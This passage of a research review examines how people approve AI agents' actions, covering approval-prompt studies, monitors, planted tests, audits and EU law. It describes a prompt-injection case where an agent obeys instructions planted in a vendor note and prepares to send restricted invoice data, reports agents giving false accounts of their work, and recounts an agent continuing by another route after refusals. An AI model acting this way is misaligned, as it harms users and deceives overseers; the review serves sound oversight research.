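The participants also had different jobs. Yan told people their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", and Hossain's volunteers only approved or denied requests. Anthropic's testers were there to code, so each prompt interrupted their work, as prompts do for most people who use agents.

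Recognising a dangerous command also takes technical knowledge, whereas anyone can see that they did not ask for a lounge pass. But a clearly dangerous command should alarm a programmer more than $12 of travel insurance alarms a traveller.

Nobody in the three studies risked their own money or data, so stakes cannot explain why the results differ. People might behave differently in real life, where they have something to lose. When real browser users saw warnings about malware and phishing, at least 77% turned back.

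Anthropic could help explain the testers' low catch rate by publishing how often they refused harmless commands. People who reviewed every action in Yan's study had a *d′* of about 1.8. If the testers could distinguish dangerous commands equally well, their low catch rate would imply that they refused only about 0.2% of harmless ones. A much higher rate would mean that they were worse at recognising danger, not just less willing to refuse.

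For someone who uses a coding agent all day, the catch rate is probably closer to Anthropic's 14% than to Yan's 60%, because dangerous commands are rare and approval prompts interrupt other work. Someone who approves a few purchases a week may do about as well as Yan's participants.

### Reviewing agents' code over months

None of these studies followed the same people for longer than a session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer in code review, another kind of approval gate. In many software projects, an agent's proposed change is added to the code only after a person has reviewed it. The study examined 11,429 reviews from about seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes on GitHub, where programmers share code.

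Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Many of the other reviews contained only comments. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. The changes had not become smaller. Meanwhile, approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

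Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this pattern, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers who find fewer faults have less to write about. The agents received updates during those months, and nobody measured the quality of their code. The study is good evidence that people treat agents' work differently as they gain experience with it, but not that they miss more faults.

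A laboratory study suggests that alertness can fade much faster. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults made the automated tests fail. Others were hidden, meaning that the tests passed and people had to look further to find them. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

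Participants caught a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A visible failure may put people on guard only briefly, but 11 cases are too few to be confident of that. Overall, participants did no better on hidden faults after a visible failure than before one.

### Why people approve

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

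Repetition was one reason. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar things, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Deadlines made things worse. An interviewee with three hours to deliver work would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

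Other interviewees had better reasons to relax. Some let the agent work in a sandbox, where a mistake could do little damage, and others paid less attention after it had done well several times. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it is sensible for a reviewer to check less as the applicant improves. But the second group was judging the agent by its ordinary work, which may reveal little about how it behaves in the rare case when something goes badly wrong.

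In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers may have tried to do the same, but most of them did not catch the dangerous command. People may overestimate how careful they are, or the testers may have been less careful because the code was not theirs.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives more reason to doubt that people know where to be careful. Of the 203 developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A developer who reviews code carefully can therefore still approve commands without close review, even though a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

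Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about such problems is unlikely to make anyone careless, so it is more likely that the adjustment missed some difference in how the two groups work. Still, these results give little reason to think that warning users about dangerous agents will make them read approval prompts.

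Some developers approve quickly because they rely on other checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. A careless approval matters less if a later review catches the mistake, but a review can't undo a command that has already sent a password to a stranger.

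Refusing an action may not prevent it, either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex while fixing a bug. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

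## What must a reviewer see to judge an agent's action?

A reviewer can read every word of a permission prompt and still approve a harmful action, because the prompt may leave out the fact that makes the action harmful. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt. The study also tested the effect of showing people more information.

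### The invoice case

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a note from a vendor in which an attacker has planted instructions. It obeys them and copies the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`. Then it asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

This request to send a file to the auditor is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier and what the user said at the start. The request itself looks fine, since the user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, a reviewer can see the problem in the request itself, for example when the agent asks to send money to someone the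 user has ruled out.

Asking the user to approve every step might not help. Copying rows into a file on the user's own machine does no harm by itself, and sending a file to the auditor is part of the task. To know that the file shouldn't be sent, the user would have to remember that the agent had copied those rows into it. A standing rule that allows messages to the auditor would also let the file through.

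### Four versions of the prompt

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. Each person approved or denied 12 requests, six of them malicious, which made 960 decisions in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps. These were the interfaces:

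- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
- The ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the result of the action.

For the invoice case, the ledger showed the user's restriction word for word at the top. Just above the buttons was a statement that the attachment contained material from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The ledger also highlighted the two log entries that supported this statement. The volunteers still had to work out for themselves whether the action broke the user's instructions.

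| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | *c* − *f*, in points | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 36.7 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 46.7 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 55.0 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 61.7 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The gap *c* − *f* grew with each addition, and *d′* rose from about 1.3 with the conventional prompt to about 1.8 with the ledger. People had therefore become better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, not just more willing to refuse.

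Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 29 with the ledger. The gain from organising the facts is uncertain. After adjusting for factors such as task type and length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. But the 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

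The ledger showed no benefit when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better. However, 7 of 30 is close to the ledger's overall rate, so volunteers using the ledger did not approve these violations more often than other violations. With so few cases, chance could also have hidden a real difference.

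Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were unsafe and people refused at the same rates as the volunteers did, they would catch about three more unsafe requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt. They would also wrongly refuse about 58 more acceptable ones and, at the median speeds, spend nearly five more hours deciding. People would probably refuse less often when unsafe requests are this rare, and they may stop reading the extra detail.

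### Commands and their effects

An approval prompt can state the result of an action only if that result is known beforehand. With many commands, neither the user nor the agent knows it. In 31 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, part of the problem was that the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

Some of these commands were long, complicated scripts on a single line, but short ones can be just as hard to judge. Anyone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the file `setup.py` contains. `cargo build`, which compiles a program written in Rust, can run scripts that come with the libraries the program uses. If an attacker has tampered with one of those libraries, its script could read the user's SSH key (a file that gives access to other computers) and change the user's command-line settings, but the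 prompt would still show only `cargo build`.

This differs from the invoice case, where a record of the agent's earlier steps contained the missing fact. Here, even an honest agent cannot warn the user, because it has not seen what the library's script does.

One solution is to run the command but hold back its changes. The team that did the 290-report analysis built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can see which files changed and undo mistakes. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, such as a deleted log or a stranger's key added to the list of keys that allow login.

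The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they had not yet reached the real files, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to intervene less.

Some actions must be reviewed before they happen because their effects can't be undone, such as an agent reading a password. YoloFS therefore interrupts a command when it tries to open a sensitive file and asks the user about that file. Deciding whether a command may read your SSH key is much easier than deciding whether to allow `cargo build`. But YoloFS controls only files, so an email or a payment needs some other safeguard.

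The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* had a similar difficulty. They judged agents mainly by what they could observe, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what the agents did with their data. The study recommends that permission prompts make clear what an action will do and whether the user can reverse it.

### When a better display misleads

A display can also make people more confident without making them better at finding mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

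The initial study used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One participant ordering food read and believed that the agent had put three items in the cart, although the cart held only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of the attempts, the agent had failed to find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

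Next, the researchers tried three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the design may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still include one that was badly executed, and a summary of the sequence may not show it.

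For the last study, the researchers built a display that combined the requirements and assumptions with links to the evidence, and put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had apparently met. Twelve new participants used both this display and the ordinary one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average time taken to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
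| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the catch rate did not change and the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. Participants became faster at finding errors, but also more confident when they missed them.

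Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement that the record wrongly listed as met still got a check mark. A participant who saw both the record and the check mark could easily mistake the mark for independent confirmation.

The study was small, and its participants judged answers instead of approving actions. They could also look things up online, and many repeated the task themselves, which may have made the choice of display matter less. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence seemed to match their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. But the ledger's statements were always correct, so we can't tell from that study how people respond to false ones.

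Passing tests can reassure people in the same way as check marks. Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden faults, had told them that the automated tests covered just the basic functions. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did some further checking, but it often missed the point:

| What participants did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
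| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two faults in different ways. In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could be wrong with the code, not just whether it worked.

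Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the hidden fault. In the first of two rounds, those who fixed it rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 on average, and those who missed it at 4.12. After seeing their results, participants fixed 51% of hidden faults in the second round, up from 28%. They did extra checks no more often, but their checks were better aimed. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could show what a passed test establishes and which requirements nobody has tested, but they did not try this.

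### Who should write the summary

Few people will read the complete log of a long task, so someone or something has to condense it. The agent is an obvious choice because it did the work and writes fluently, but it is also the one requesting approval. A user who relies on its summary is in much the same position as the judges who approved surveillance of Carter Page without knowing what the FBI had left out of its applications.

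In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and few readers would want a report that lists them all.

More worryingly, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent strayed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. They compared only broad types of action, such as reading files and running commands, so this is a rough measure. Still, a user who has approved a plan could read a report that matches it and have no reason to look further.

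Agents' reports also contain false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports, or 37%. Many of these claims accompany real work. In one case, an agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user did not get the change they wanted.

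Developers notice some of these errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 occasions on which developers corrected an agent or objected to its actions. In 22.6% of them, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, even as the overall rate of corrections and objections fell. The count leaves out false reports that nobody challenged.

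The 290 reports of damaged and leaked files include more extreme cases. Where the agent's reaction is known, in 68% of cases it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account. People are more likely to publish dramatic failures, so these percentages do not describe agents in general. All this evidence concerns accounts agents gave during or after their work, but an agent that misdescribes a finished action may also misdescribe a proposed one.

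The alternative is a separate program that works from a record the agent cannot alter. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each action and its results and never reads the agent's account of them. It also tracks which files were used to make others. Once the agent has used the raw invoice rows to make `report.csv`, the monitor treats that file and any copy of it as possibly containing those rows.

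In tests without human reviewers, the monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations (89%) and raised false alarms about 5 of 120 harmless actions. Its detection of cumulative violations depended heavily on keeping track of earlier steps. It normally detected 86% of them, but only 60% without the links between files and 20% without any memory of earlier steps.

Even this monitor would sometimes mislead a reviewer. Volunteers who saw a correct summary in the ledger caught 75.8% of unsafe requests. Suppose that the monitor writes the summary instead, and that people approve every violation it fails to recognise. The catch rate would then be

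0.892 × 0.758 ≈ 68%

That is about the same as the volunteers achieved with the plain log, so the monitor's mistakes could cancel the benefit of organising the facts. The monitor also depends on a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, detection of cumulative violations fell to 64%. To limit this risk, the monitor reports that evidence is missing instead of treating the action as safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong summaries.

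Another option is to let the agent write the account and have a second program check it. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares each claim in an agent's report with the log of its work. It flagged 87% of false or unsupported claims and about 2% of sound ones. When the researchers just asked the AI model it runs on to find bad claims, the model flagged only 60% of them. But such a checker can miss a fact that the report never mentions, which was also the weakness of the FBI supervisors' checks.

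The recorded facts in an approval prompt should therefore come from a program other than the agent. The agent's explanation can still be useful if the prompt labels it as the agent's own, because a log records what the agent did but not always why. In the invoice case, the agent might explain that the auditor needs `report.csv` to finish the reconciliation. The prompt would show, next to that explanation, that the file may contain the invoice rows the user had told the agent not to send.

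## What keeps review substantive?

An approval prompt that shows the right facts helps only if the reviewer reads it and is willing to refuse. Courts, airports and researchers have tried several ways to keep reviewers careful. Planted tests have the strongest evidence. Measures that make people stop and think come next, though their results in experiments are mixed. Audits and feedback rank third, with support mostly from other kinds of work. There is very little evidence on whether outside advocates improve decisions, and even less on independent reviewers. Nearly all of these measures take reviewers' time, so they are easier to use when a reviewer gets ten requests a day than when they get three hundred.

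### How agents differ from courts

Several of these measures come from courts, where the number of requests and other conditions differ. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 352 applications to the surveillance court in all of 2024, excluding Section 702 programmes, whereas Anthropic says permission prompts leave a developer with "dozens or hundreds" of important security decisions to make every day.

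| | Courts | A person supervising an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 352 a year for the surveillance court; roughly 30 a day for all of Utah's judges together | Dozens or hundreds a day for one person |
| Interest in the result | Judges should be neutral | Users usually want the task finished |
| Records | Utah's agencies delete refused affidavits within months | Software can keep every request, answer and response time |
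| Planting a test | Someone has to invent a convincing case and deceive a judge | Software changes the text of a prompt |
| Mistakes | Nobody can undo a search | Users can undo some actions, such as edits to files |

A high volume of requests makes some measures impractical. Spending an extra five minutes on each application would add about 29 hours a year to the surveillance court's work, but nearly 17 hours a day for a user who gets 200 prompts a day. The same volume also makes testing much easier, because a user's catch rate can be measured within weeks.

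A user can let an agent make reversible changes, such as file edits, and review them later. This leaves more time to review irreversible actions, such as sending an email, before the agent takes them.

### Planted tests

At many airports, software occasionally adds a fake bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again with the fake item removed.

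The tests are useful first as a measurement. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fake items appeared in 2.9% of the images. Screeners' scores on the fake items predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. An earlier study found a modest link in one dataset and none in another.

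A single test reveals little about one person, because some fake items are much harder to spot than others. Buser and colleagues therefore calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from real differences between screeners and not from luck. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average screener caught less than 90% of the fake items. If a set of tests has reliability *ρ*, a set *k* times as long has a reliability of

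*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

By this formula, it takes about 170 tests to reach a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 390 to reach 0.9. If a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, its reliability should be at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9.

If 3% of an agent's permission prompts were tests, a user who answers 200 prompts a day would face six tests a day and reach 100 in about 17 working days. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of roughly 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. At that speed, the six tests would take less than two minutes a day. With the same 3% share of tests, the surveillance court would receive about 11 fake applications a year, and its 11 judges would need about a century to complete 100 tests each.

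Anthropic planted only one command per session. With 1,053 testers, that was enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about two percentage points, but not to identify which testers were careless. A product could identify careless users by testing them regularly. It would show a fake prompt without running the command, tell the user afterwards that it was a test, and then show the real prompt. It should sometimes plant unusual but harmless commands too, because otherwise a user who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

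Planted tests may also improve people's performance by making danger seem less rare. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding tests raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Another experiment suggested that the gain came from targets seeming more common, not from feedback alone.

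The improvement did not extend to targets that never appeared in the tests. When all the tests used one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking helps explain why. With the tests, students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the tests used most, but they did not look at more of each image before answering "absent".

A user whose tests all involve deleted files might get no better at noticing a stolen password. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 fake images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A company that tests users of agents would need a similarly varied and changing set of dangerous commands.

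The students also saw far more tests than most users would tolerate. In the first experiment, the tests raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. Airports plant fake items in only 1% to 4% of bags, and the experiments do not show how much testing at that rate improves detection.

Unrealistic tests may measure how well reviewers recognise tests rather than how well they spot real threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that some fake threats look artificial, which could make the tests less effective. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions would likewise easily recognise a command to wipe a server as a test if the agent were changing the colours of a web page.

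Other studies are less favourable to planted tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to keep people from missing rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. The case for using planted tests to measure review is therefore stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

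Measuring performance can lead to improvements, for instance by showing when attention fails. EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a four-month field study in which screeners worked for up to 60 minutes. Their catch rate fell over time only when they had to inspect many images per minute. If the same is true of permission prompts, slowing the flow of requests may matter more than compulsory breaks.

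### Making people stop and think

The simplest way to stop people from approving too quickly is to disable the button for a few seconds, but the evidence for this is mixed. Forced delays did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in Wolfe's experiments, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which they reduced it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* argues that a timer might not help judges, because the officer would wait longer but the judge might not spend the extra time reading.

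In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that interrupted people's habit of accepting an AI's suggestions. The 199 participants made decisions with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that simply showed the suggestion with an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

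Users could not do this for every command, because 200 prompts a day at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. They could do it once per task, for example by writing down, before they see the agent's plan, what it must not change. Someone who has just written "leave the live database alone" should more easily notice a plan that alters the database.

Changing the question can help too, though perhaps not enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when other researchers then asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. Similarly, a user asked to pick the riskiest of ten waiting commands might choose correctly and then approve it anyway.

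Asking for a written reason could also slow people down, but the effect depends on whether approval or refusal requires one. In Utah, a judge approves a warrant with a click but may spend extra time explaining a refusal, which makes approval easier for a judge in a hurry. Agent software could instead let users refuse with one click and ask them for a sentence of explanation before they approve an irreversible action. But users might soon paste in the same sentence every time, just as police officers reuse standard paragraphs in their affidavits.

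People can also benefit from a chance to change their minds. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their last answer. An agent could similarly hold an approved email for 30 seconds so that the user could cancel it. This delay would take the user almost no effort, but it would not help someone who never noticed the problem, and hasty key presses explain the low-prevalence effect only in some circumstances.

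### Audits after approval

Reviewers may take more care if they know someone could check their decisions later. *Unwarranted Warrants?* proposes that a second judge occasionally review every decision a judge makes during a randomly chosen hour. Alternatively, judges could go over a sample of their past decisions with colleagues, police officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Similar meetings could show police officers where they had written careless affidavits or asked for too much.

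De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley admit that their proposals have less empirical support than their findings about review times. The proposals rely on research about audits in other settings, especially experiments in which the threat of an audit affected how people reported their taxes. A tax auditor can compare a return with bank records, but it is harder to determine whether a judge should have found probable cause.

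Random audits also find few mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a user approves 200 actions a day and one approval in 1,000 is a mistake. An auditor who rechecks 5% of the approvals examines ten a day and finds a mistake about once every 100 working days.

With agents, software can choose better cases for the auditor by selecting approvals that an automatic check would have blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have picked out 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved, or 88%. An earlier version of the same check blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so at that rate the auditor would see less than one false alarm a day from this user. A company could instead use the check to block the commands, as auto mode does. The audit is for companies that want people to keep making the decisions, and it prevents harm directly only when someone can still undo the action.

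An audit also has to look for the right kind of mistake. The FBI's old accuracy reviews of its surveillance court applications could not reveal facts that an application left out. After the Carter Page case, the FBI changed its forms so that agents had to confirm they had disclosed information that might cast doubt on the application, and the Justice Department began its separate reviews for completeness.

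These reforms address the main failure in the Page case, but the new confirmation is still a signature, and supervisors had signed the old forms too. The completeness reviews are more promising because someone has to search the FBI's records for missing facts. A good test would be to compare how many important omissions the same completeness review finds in applications from before and after the reforms.

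The equivalent for agents is to compare a request with the full log of what the agent did. Software can do this for every request with little effort, provided that the agent cannot alter the log. Somebody also has to use the results, which FBI headquarters failed to do with its own accuracy reviews.

### Feedback on past decisions

Judges who saw early results from Utah were shocked that anyone could review a warrant in under a minute. The researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews, and suggest that judges ask their courts for data on their own reviews. The researchers could not show individual judges their figures because a research ethics board restricted it.

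Telling judges how long their colleagues take would take little extra work, since the computer system already records the times. But the supporting evidence comes from people who changed how much electricity they used, or whether they voted, after learning what others did. De Figueiredo and colleagues know of no such experiment on judges. Careful judges might also speed up after learning that their colleagues take three minutes.

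Judges could also learn what their warrants led to. If a judge approved 50 searches for drugs and the police found drugs in only five, the judge might ask more questions about the evidence. This feedback is imperfect because the result of a search doesn't prove whether the search was justified. It also covers only approvals, since the police do not carry out the searches that a judge refuses.

Some feedback makes reviewers worse. Caruso and colleagues found that when people received feedback after every image, rarity shifted their decision threshold by almost one standard deviation more than it did without feedback. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but that result comes from six comparisons in one publication.

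Telling an agent's users after each harmless command that all went well could therefore do harm. A weekly summary seems safer. It might show a user that they approved 990 of 1,000 ordinary requests, took two seconds over a typical one and caught 3 of 30 planted commands. The last figure is the most useful, because ordinary work rarely shows people what they missed. It is unknown whether such a summary would change anyone's behaviour.

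### An opposing voice

Only the government normally appears before the surveillance court, but the court can appoint an outside lawyer to give it independent advice. It must do so when an application raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. In April 2024, Congress extended this requirement to Section 702 programmes, with an additional exception for appointments that would probably cause undue delay.

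The court and its appeal court made seven such appointments in 2024, involving five people, and did not use either exception. The appointments may have involved fewer than seven separate matters, because both courts may have appointed the same person, or one court several people, for a single matter. The surveillance court modified or partly denied 87 requests in 2024, so most of its changes came about without an outside lawyer.

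The appointments do not show whether the advice improved any decisions. An outside lawyer might persuade the court to reject the government's reading of a law, but would have been no better than the judges at spotting what the FBI had left out of the Carter Page applications.

The 2024 law also addresses ordinary applications. The court's presiding judge must designate lawyers to review requests for electronic surveillance of US citizens and permanent residents, and to give the judge a written analysis of any weaknesses. This should make judges less likely to overlook a visible gap in the evidence. It will help less when the government has left information out of the application, unless the lawyers' questions lead it to disclose more.

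When an agent asks for approval, a second AI model could argue the opposing side by giving the user the best reason to refuse. It would cost far less than a lawyer with a security clearance and could search the agent's complete log, so it might find facts missing from the request. But if it objected to every command, users would learn to ignore its objections, as they do other repeated messages. It would also need testing on harmless requests, since a persuasive objection could make people refuse those too.

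### Reviewers who do not gain from a yes

Users have an interest in saying yes, so an obvious remedy is to have someone else approve the most serious actions. *Unwarranted Warrants?* suggests similar measures for Utah: specialists who review only warrants, panels of magistrates for dangerous or technically complicated searches, and compulsory review by a prosecutor or police chief for certain kinds of warrant.

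Specialists would have more time and expertise, but they would also deal with the same police officers every day, which could make them reluctant to refuse their applications. Prosecutors and police chiefs are less independent than judges, although they can reject a weak application before it reaches a judge. All of these proposals need money or staff, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* doesn't measure how much they would improve decisions.

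Independent review matters most when the harm would fall on someone other than the approver. A programmer asked to let an agent overwrite their notes has a good reason to be careful. An employee asked to let it send customers' addresses to a contractor may have little to lose, so a colleague outside the project would be a better reviewer. But the colleague would know less about what the task requires and would have to stop their own work to find out.

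A second reviewer also adds little if neither person pays attention. Suppose that two people review every action independently and either can stop it. With catch rate *c* for each, together they catch

1 − (1 − *c*)²

If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%. If each caught 60%, the rate among people who approved every action in Yan's study, they would catch 84%. The true figures would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same things and each may rely on the other to look. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that experiments have had mixed results on whether a second searcher reduces the low-prevalence effect.

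An automatic check, which has no incentive to finish the task, caught far more of the planted commands than Anthropic's testers did. The check and the testers differed in many other ways, so the result provides little evidence about whether independence itself made the difference. The company that supplies the check also benefits when users see fewer interruptions.

### What the law demands

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

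The Act therefore requires a capable reviewer. But it sets no minimum catch rate, and it does not always require approval before each action, because in some cases the power to stop the system may be enough. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, so an agent that only helps a programmer write code will usually fall outside these rules.

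These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For AI systems inside products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Companies must already support their staff's understanding of AI, which could include training people who supervise agents, but that duty does not require any review.

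The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers different cases. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as explicit consent. The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states left this change out.

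Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who approves everything. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture. If an agent turns down 300 loan applications a day and a bank employee confirms each refusal within seconds, the decisions would probably still count as automated under the law. But the GDPR does not cover an employee who carelessly lets an agent delete the company's own code, because that is not a decision about a person.

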